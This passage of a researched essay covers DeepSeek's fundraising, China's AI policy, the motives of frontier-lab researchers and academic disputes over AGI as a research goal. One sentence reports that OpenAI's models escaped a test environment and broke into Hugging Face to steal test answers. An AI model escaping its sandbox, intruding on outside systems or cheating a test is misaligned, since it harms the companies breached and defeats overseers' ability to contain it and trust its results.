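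Liang could be selective about investors because he had put in about 20 billion yuan himself. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that outsiders had to invest through a partnership he manages, without votes, and keep their money in for five years. Only the state's AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, the fund had at one point planned to lead the round but put in only about $150 million.

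| | First round, closed by June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | About 2 per cent | About 27 per cent |
| Liang's stake in DeepSeek afterwards | 81.65 per cent | 67.4 per cent |

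Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays the investor figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) gives the figures for Liang's stake. Officials had already shown an interest in Liang in January 2025, when they invited him to a symposium to give his views on government policy. Reuters covered the invitation in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, carried by Fidelity. His remark about the government was close to true in May 2026, since the state fund was buying shares, not making a grant. By October state investors had supplied about 28 billion yuan in one round.

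Liang still controls the company, so outsiders can't order him to change direction. But some investors have pressed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint, and it is strengthening the teams that build agents. It is also preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027. Public shareholders would expect accounts and forecasts that a hedge fund didn't need when it was paying for DeepSeek out of its own profits.

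DeepSeek has also moved towards robotics. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026) reports that the company took 2 per cent of the robot maker Unitree and agreed to lead an investment in a robotics start-up. The Taiwanese news site Anue reported that it began recruiting robotics researchers in November. Liang had told investors in May that AGI would eventually require a body, because most human needs are physical. The move could also be seen as the industrial use of AI that the State Council wants.

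### Whether China is racing to AGI

Analysts disagree about how to interpret China's AI efforts. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, treats AI Plus as a directive to spread AI through the economy. CSET's study of Chinese critics of language models stresses the search for general AI, including by routes that American companies neglect. The two accounts partly describe different people. The State Council wrote the adoption targets, while the scientists CSET studied have their own goal of general AI.

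The strongest evidence for the first reading is that the government's national and local targets measure the use of AI. In the manufacturing plan, even general-purpose models are a means to better factories. If Chinese leaders thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive advantage, it would be strange to let DeepSeek depend on a hedge fund's profits for three years. The possibility of a secret programme alongside the public one can't count for much, because secret programmes are hard to rule out anywhere.

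On the other side, BIGAI has state backing and aims at general AI, and state investment in DeepSeek grew suddenly after its founder, Liang, told investors that he was pursuing AGI. July 2026 headlines on Anue also described the heads of Zhipu and MiniMax, two rival Chinese companies, as betting on AGI along with Liang. The state money is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investors included China Life, an insurer, and CITIC Securities, which DeepSeek had hired to prepare its listing, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). They could have been buying shares ahead of a listing, as insurers and brokers do everywhere. The national AI fund, whose purpose is closer to policy, put in the same 1 billion yuan as before.

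The shortage of chips complicates both readings. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in 2024 Liang said that these restrictions, not money, were his problem. A government short of chips might promote applications whatever it thought of AGI, because using existing models takes far less computing than training new ones. The adoption targets are therefore a poor guide to what Beijing would do with unlimited computing power.

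On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is mainly spreading AI applications, while several laboratories pursue AGI with its tolerance and, since 2026, more of its money. China therefore also has a divide between general and applied work, though Americans may have influenced it, since Zhu developed his programme in Los Angeles and Liang often discusses OpenAI in interviews. Liang also had less need than OpenAI's founders to make promises to investors when he started, because he owned a profitable trading firm.

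Companies, like governments, can back both kinds of work. In January 2026 Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said at Davos that people think of AI as "one big super system" called AGI, but that there are actually many models for different purposes. Tencent Cloud (2026) published his remarks in a press release about offering customers a choice of models. By the end of October Tencent had invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

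## Why researchers join, stay at and leave the frontier laboratories

People may work at a laboratory for reasons other than its aim. DeepSeek's founder, for example, may want AGI out of curiosity and still employ engineers who came for the salary. If a laboratory's staff have the same motives as other AI researchers, the case that building AGI is a separate enterprise is weaker. Researchers at the frontier laboratories readily say they are motivated by curiosity, by wanting to help humanity, and by wanting to build AGI carefully before someone careless does. Outsiders more often suspect that they are motivated by money and prestige.

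### Curiosity

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks and by then worked for Google, gave the main talk at a Royal Society meeting in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes his conversation there with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Hinton didn't expect AI before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

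Hinton was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later said that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it once it works. Hinton's answer is easier to believe because it is unflattering to him.

But Bostrom had asked Hinton about research, not about Google. In 2025 Hinton said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that he had joined the company because he needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties and couldn't earn it at a university. Both answers can be true. He kept working on neural networks for forty years out of curiosity, and he went to Google partly for the money.

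Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, at 75, and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. By then he thought machines might surpass people within 5 to 20 years. The appeal of discovery may have outweighed the danger for him only while the danger seemed decades away. The New Yorker's *ARE WE DOOMED* (2024) reports that his advice on AI safeguards was "to be seventy-six", and his age also meant that he gave up less by leaving than a younger man would have.

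Curiosity doesn't tell an AGI researcher from any other kind. Feng-hsiung Hsu could have said the same about designing a chess chip.

### Helping humanity

Demis Hassabis spoke at the same Royal Society meeting about building artificial scientists to take on climate change, disease and poverty. People still give that reason. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, explaining the decision to sign an open letter in 2026, described being on the side of "eliminating death and disease".

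It is hard to test whether a researcher wants AGI for another purpose, such as curing a disease, because almost any job at a laboratory could serve that purpose. Someone who wants to cure a disease could also work on a specialised system like AlphaFold and see results sooner. Anyone who works on a general model for that reason has to believe that it will eventually help more.

A wish to prevent harm is more distinctive. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in 2026 that he had dedicated his career to AGI safety because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly for humanity. People who join a maker of X-ray software are not trying to prevent a catastrophe that such software might cause. If many people joined the frontier laboratories to prevent harm, their motives differ from those of most AI researchers. This motive also needs the most explanation, because many of the people who give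 it are helping to build the technology they fear.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

Their usual explanation is the one on which Anthropic was founded. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and several other former colleagues. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, they wanted people to build AI more carefully and safely. Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others who care less about safety.

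The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Someone will build AGI soon whether or not the careful group takes part.
2. The result will be safer if careful people build it.
3. A laboratory needs models near the frontier to have much influence on how it goes.
4. By joining, the careful group doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

The trade-off can be written down. Suppose the chance of disaster is r₁ if the careful group gets there first and r₂ if someone else does. Joining raises the careful group's chance of being first by q, and the faster race adds s to the risk whoever wins. Then joining makes the world safer only if

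q × (r₂ − r₁) > s.

If, for illustration, r₂ is 20 per cent, r₁ is 10 per cent and q is 30 points, the left-hand side is 3 points, and joining would be a mistake if the race added more than 3 points of risk. Nobody knows the real values. For a single employee, both sides are tiny while the salary is large, so a person can accept the argument in good faith and never feel any pressure to check it.

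The laboratories' history gives some reason to doubt the fourth condition, because people who worried about the race have twice added a competitor to it. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google, and Amodei's group started Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon, who researched pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of text) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, attacked the argument when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries his post in Turkish translation. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt they had to build the technology themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company, because it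 requires extraordinary confidence that there is no better option.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evidently, researchers can agree about the danger and still differ on whether to leave.

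### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 staff at the competing laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

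The statement's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the ability to pause later. The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

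akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 1,134 names, of which 267 are anonymous. They include Amodei, Clark, Kaplan and Olah from Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer Mark Chen from OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, who is Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a comparison that Andrew Trask made with each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

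| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The high share of Anthropic employees who signed the petition fits the idea that the company attracts people who worry about AGI. But its chief executive had signed and the company publicly supported the petition, so signing there carried little risk and some employees may have felt they should. OpenAI endorsed the petition too. The headcounts include everyone from recruiters to sales staff, and the share among senior researchers was clearly much higher.

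The statement gives some evidence about motives. If "someone will build it anyway" were only an excuse, people who relied on it would have little reason to ask for a system that could take the excuse away. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation they say they are in as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. An outside body that could check on every laboratory at once would change those incentives.

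Researchers gave up very little by signing, though, and a common speed limit could also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they apply to. Some other comments are hard to read as public relations. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find but now rather wished they were harder.

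### Money

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that they weren't simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied that the three had received $100 million for signing.

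Meta's large pay offers that summer did not always succeed at first. According to the New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, refused a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch joined Meta in October, on terms that neither side has published.

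Deitke turned down Meta's first offer and accepted one twice as large, but money wasn't the only thing on offer. Zuckerberg also visited him in person, which showed him how much his work would matter at Meta. Zuckerberg said the researchers he talked to wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many graphics chips as possible. A researcher might want chips out of curiosity, to benefit humanity or to advance a career.

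Altman told OpenAI's staff that missionaries would beat mercenaries, a flattering message from an employer when a rival is offering more money. Amodei said that Anthropic wouldn't match Meta's offers to individuals because that would be unfair to their colleagues, and that many of his employees had turned Meta down. Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, so loyalty to the mission and the prospect of financial gain both gave them reason to stay.

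In 2016 OpenAI was still a nonprofit and couldn't give anyone shares, but its tax filing shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year. Sutskever told the New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times as much. The size of his pay suggests that money mattered in recruiting him, but if he did refuse larger offers, he also had other reasons to choose OpenAI.

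Expectations about AGI can also change which jobs are in a researcher's self-interest. In a short informal post without data, *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) points out that someone who expects AGI to make human labour worthless and its owners permanently rich has only a few years left to earn money. On that view, a frontier laboratory is the obvious place to work even for someone who cares about nobody else.

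Mironov also compares getting AGI in 3 years, with a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone, to getting it in 15 years, with a 5 per cent chance. In either case, AGI that doesn't kill everyone has a 20 per cent chance of curing all illness, including ageing. The fast option gives a healthy 30-year-old about a 16 per cent chance of being cured (0.8 × 0.2), and the slow one about 19 per cent (0.95 × 0.2). Only about a third of 75-year-olds reach 90, so the slow option gives them about a 6 per cent chance and the fast one about 14 per cent. Mironov says the numbers are made up, but the example shows how selfish people of different ages can disagree about speed.

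### Coxon's shares

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found its safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting in Greek. But he concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and announced on 8 September that he was leaving.

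Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned. Employees there must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably owned their shares by then. Coxon said he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners later.

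Coxon made a real sacrifice, though of unknown size, but fame can be a reward too, and his resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day. He also kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon answered, according to NDTV. He said he would donate the shares if he thought it would change anything. He seems to have changed his mind soon afterwards, since Zvi's *AI #195* lists his pledge to donate his equity.

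Reich thought that Coxon's OpenAI shares damaged his credibility. They would weaken a claim to moral purity, but Coxon wasn't making one. They are slight evidence that he was sincere, because he was arguing for a government-enforced slowdown, which would probably reduce their value.

At Stanford he said he was no longer sure that leaving had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. His job at both companies had been to make the models more capable. Coxon also said that the laboratories talk about slowing down only to stop their staff from leaving in large numbers. That may be too cynical, given that some executives signed the statement. If he is even partly right, employees' convictions constrain the companies, and a threat to leave could have more effect than a resignation.

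When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, its exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he put the value of his shares at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after the terms became public. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. Agreements like these distort the evidence on motives, because the people with the strongest objections may be unable to state them.

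Not everyone who leaves has chosen to go. Zvi, in *AI #189*, mentions that OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026.

### Prestige

Prestige is the hardest motive to isolate. The people with the most influence over AGI also know the most powerful people, appear in the press and own valuable shares. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that wanting impact is therefore hard to tell apart from wanting to be close to wealth and prestige. A researcher who moves to the most important laboratory to do the most good would behave exactly like one who wants to be important, and may not know their own motive.

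The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has the contrary impression that most people at the laboratories are sincere. Coxon's resignation post partly supports him. Coxon wrote that the builders earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public but express them in private. People who exaggerated the danger for effect would sound more afraid in public than in private. Coxon also had little reason to flatter former colleagues, since he was accusing them of gambling with other people's lives.

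Ngo and Bach don't really contradict each other. A person can sincerely fear AGI and want to make it safe, and still be most convinced by a plan that involves working for a famous employer. A better test of sincerity would be whether people do helpful work that brings them no credit. The anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" got no public recognition for signing, which suggests they were sincere, though anonymity may also have hidden their names from their employers. By contrast, the OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought his pseudonym was cooler.

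### Other AI researchers

Similar incentives were drawing AI researchers out of universities well before most companies talked about AGI. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that companies were hiring PhDs so quickly that some in the field feared for academic research. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. It attributes industry's dominance to computing power, large datasets and skilled people. By 2021 the average industrial model was 29 times larger than the average academic one, so researchers who wanted to work on large models had few options outside companies.

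Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked moves to industry through the affiliations listed on researchers' papers. Deep learning researchers and those with more citations were more likely to leave for industry. The influence of those who left, measured by citations, rose after the move and then declined. This suggests that a company job isn't a reliable way to win esteem among academics, although citations don't measure prestige inside the industry.

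Neither study asked people why they moved. In *A Taste for Science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about their preferences. Those who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and less about independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists. The survey predates the frontier laboratories and covered many fields, so it can only suggest what to expect of AI researchers.

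Pay and computing power attract people to frontier laboratories, but also to companies that use AI to rank adverts. They explain why researchers leave universities, but not why they choose Anthropic over Amazon. The motive that seems specific to the frontier laboratories is fear of AGI, combined with the belief that one can reduce the danger by helping to build it. This clearly motivates some people, but nobody has shown whether they make up a tenth of the staff or half.

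No published survey seems to ask employees of these laboratories why they took their jobs, or to compare their answers with those of similar AI researchers elsewhere. Published surveys measure other things. For example, according to Zvi's *AI #191*, 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect its Claude models to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. That expectation might help to explain why they stay, but people could hold it and still work there mainly for the money. Asking them directly would also have limits, since staff who know the company's mission well know which answer sounds best.

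Researchers who study motives could learn more from the jobs people choose than from the opinions they give. They could ask AI doctoral graduates to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, access to chips, freedom to publish and whether the project aims at AGI, then work out how much pay people would give up for each of the other features. They could also look for people who turned down a frontier laboratory, who rarely appear in the evidence unless the offer was large enough to be reported in newspapers.

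## The dispute in academic research over AGI as a goal

While staff at the frontier laboratories argue about how fast to build AGI, other researchers dispute whether their field should aim for it. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading meetings, sixteen researchers published *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. A north-star goal is one that guides a whole field. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance was the first author, and two co-authors worked at Google, which owns DeepMind.

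In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Blili-Hamelin and two co-authors. Blili-Hamelin said the project began in spring 2023, when the computer scientist Talia Ringer gathered a large group to think critically about AGI. They wrote for other AI researchers because they thought researchers had a special duty to help people tell hype from reality.

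Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing worthwhile goals. They accept that AI research would have these problems anyway, but argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

### The illusion of consensus

People who use the term AGI can easily assume that they share a goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investor SoftBank, said at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face wondered what his listeners thought he meant. He could have meant a machine that does most paid work, one that learns as broadly as a person, or one that earns a great deal of money, and each would require different research.

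Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept the use of contested terms but object to hiding the disagreement over what they mean. Researchers disagree about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, for example, and those disagreements are useful because they bring out conflicting values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind with openly setting out how accounts of AGI differ.

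The illusion that researchers agree about AGI probably affects politicians and investors more than researchers themselves. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing, 58 per cent agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field, and 57 per cent thought recent research had brought it significantly closer. Researchers evidently knew they disagreed even before ChatGPT.

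### The goal lottery

In a "goal lottery", a goal wins because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without enough scientific, practical or social merit to justify it. The name comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery". In 2021 she argued that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips that do many calculations at once, which neural networks need, had become widely available.

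Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by "economically valuable work". A company has an incentive to measure a machine that way, but the definition leaves out work that matters and earns little, such as looking after a sick parent. Their other example is the pursuit of top benchmark scores. High scores bring researchers money and reputation, but a model may do worse in ordinary use because it saw the test questions in training or fit the test too closely. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC Prize's tests, because the publicity turns the tests into another contest.

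The history of AI supports the idea that luck helps decide which research succeeds, but AGI is an odd example of it. For decades incentives favoured narrow work, and people who aimed for general intelligence had trouble getting money or a hearing. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, companies also neglected deep learning while they spent heavily on expert systems. This history is a better argument for spreading money across many goals than for dropping AGI.

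### Generality debt

Technical debt builds up in software when a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. Researchers take on a similar "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, how to test it and which uses matter most.

They can put this off partly because "general" has so many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight. A model may be general because it does many tasks, can be trained for any task, copes with data it hasn't seen, or accepts pictures as well as text. Most papers that depend on the word don't define it.

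A system without a defined use is hard to test. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. The makers of X-ray software can list the scanners, patients and diseases it has to deal with, but nobody can write such a list for a system advertised as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Testers often use a broad benchmark instead, which tends to be a collection of unrelated specific tests that may have little to do with what users need.

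OpenAI's policy of releasing systems gradually is one way to do this postponed work, because people discover the uses and faults after release. But the public then does some of the testing that the maker of a narrow product would have had to do before release.

### The other traps

"Supercharging bad science" means that vague goals make claims hard to refute. Some researchers have said that a model has "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context, without showing that this resembles what people do when they imagine. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, told Hendrix about the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems in the 1990s. She found that they mainly asked whether a system worked. A scientist also has to ask whether it worked for the predicted reason.

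Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical even though it depends on judgments about what is desirable. Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of "universal intelligence" is an example, because which abilities count as intelligent depends partly on what people value, and a formula can't determine that.

The last trap is exclusion. Because large companies have most of the computing power, they have the most say in what the field pursues. AGI researchers also tend to ignore psychologists, who have studied human intelligence for generations and still don't agree on what it is.

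Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a plausible case that talk of AGI makes these problems worse, but they don't measure the effect. Measuring it would require comparing research that names AGI as its goal with similar research that doesn't.

### Would a better definition be enough?

They make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals in highly specific terms. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. More people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data. As an example of what a single goal can crowd out, Mitchell told Hendrix about a company she once worked for that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help people and AGI had nothing to do with it.

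Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against keeping AGI as the goal of AI research and defining it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels of performance. They say people usually want AGI as a north star because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "general" suggest so much that no careful definition will stop people from projecting their hopes and fears onto them. If the field must have a common goal, they would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

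Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues admit that some accounts of AGI may avoid the traps, and he told Hendrix he was surprised by how many of the accounts he read were thoughtful. Their substitute goal is at least as vague as AGI. More than half of the AGI projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues counted in 2020 already claimed it as their goal, so those projects could adopt it without changing anything.

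Their argument is strongest against making AGI the goal of the whole field. It doesn't show that nobody should pursue AGI, and a field that welcomed many goals would presumably have room for this one.

### The AAAI survey

AAAI, whose magazine had once published a plan for measuring progress towards AGI, surveyed its community about the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey was part of a study by 24 researchers, including Rodney Brooks, under AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students and just over half were in North America. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate laboratory.

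According to Brookings, 76 per cent of survey respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. Scaling up means using more computing power and data. The wording covers every current approach, although people often cite the figure as a verdict on language models.

Respondents also had to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Teun van der Weij, in a post about the results, reports that 23 per cent chose AGI and 77 per cent the alternative. The wording favoured the second option, since hardly anyone would defend an unacceptable balance of risks, and someone at DeepMind could want both. TechSpot reports that 70 per cent opposed a halt to AGI research, and that 82 per cent favoured public ownership of AGI even if a private company developed it. Most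 respondents apparently didn't put AGI first, but didn't want to stop others from working on it either.

It isn't clear how many people these percentages represent, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If only 31 per cent had answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent would be about 112 people. Some reports apply the 76 per cent to all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people.

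Respondents also differed from the people building AGI in that most were academics and many thought highly of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, as DENDRAL did. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, a view that gives them reason to doubt that larger neural networks are enough.

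Another survey shows how much the results depend on who is asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 27 per cent of participants agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers each averaged 2.40 or less.

Researchers can doubt the current method without doubting the goal. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 51 per cent of AI researchers said that their field would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 per cent disagreed. The question gave no date, so a researcher could agree with it and still expect scaling to fail.

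AAAI's respondents answered before some of the most relevant results, such as Gemini's gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematical Olympiad and GPT-6 Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers might answer differently now, as they have changed their minds quickly before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. The term usually means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

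The new results don't settle whether the 76 per cent were wrong, because the companies did more than make their models bigger. They also used reinforcement learning to train the models to work through problems at length, and built software to manage what a model keeps in its context. The results count against the prediction only if these methods are considered current approaches rather than new ideas.

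### The reasons mainstream papers give

Abeba Birhane and five colleagues studied how researchers justify their work to each other, rather than what they say in surveys about AGI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises their study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and marked the values that each paper presented as good.

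This takes judgment, so two people coded 40 per cent of the papers independently. Birhane, in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and pₑ the share on which they would have agreed by luck. If luck alone would produce agreement on 49 per cent of cases, for example, coders who agree on 80 per cent get a kappa of about 0.61. This is substantial agreement, though two careful readers still differed fairly often.

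Performance was the most common value. It appeared in 87 per cent of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites a 2021 version of the study. Other common values were generalisation, efficiency, novelty and building on earlier work. The papers rarely stated these values openly.

These are the values one would expect after thirty years of shared tasks and scores. They weaken the idea that AGI drives researchers to chase benchmarks, since the habit was already widespread in 2008, when the AGI community held its first full conference. In machine learning, "generalisation" usually means doing well on new data of the same kind, such as photographs that weren't in the training set, so valuing it doesn't necessarily mean sharing a goal with AGI research.

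*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) later extended the approach to other parts of computer science, using ten values. None of them is a distant goal such as human-level AI, although "societal implications" might cover some reasons for wanting it.

On this evidence, mainstream researchers justified their papers as improvements on earlier work, while AGI groups justify theirs by what the work is meant to lead to. But researchers write papers to get past reviewers, so the study shows which reasons reviewers accept, and a researcher could hope for AGI without mentioning it. The sample also ends in 2019, and nobody seems to have coded papers from the AGI community's journal in the same way.

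### The charge that AGI comes from an ideology

Other critics go further than Blili-Hamelin and colleagues and say that the goal serves purposes its supporters don't advertise. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal to the beliefs of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the name TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a central moral priority.

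Gebru and Torres begin their argument with twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a prominent British eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Gebru and Torres argue that the later movements kept the aim of creating superior beings but replaced selective breeding with technology. People from these movements then named, funded and promoted AGI. As a result, Gebru and Torres say, the project ranks people by intelligence and puts imagined future beings ahead of people whom AI harms now.

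AGI research does have links to transhumanism, as the early AGI meetings show. Cosmism is another of the seven ideologies, and Belsunces Gonçalves quotes the 2010 *Cosmist Manifesto*, in which Goertzel looks forward to people who upload their minds and "leave biology behind".

But the account explains only part of AGI research. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a general aim in 1955, long before most of these movements existed. Few of the AGI projects active in 2020 stated a transhumanist goal, though some may have had one without stating it. Song-Chun Zhu came to his AGI programme from vision research, and Liang Wenfeng came to his from share trading. The movements don't share a policy on AGI either, since Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to shut down its development and Goertzel opposes regulating it.

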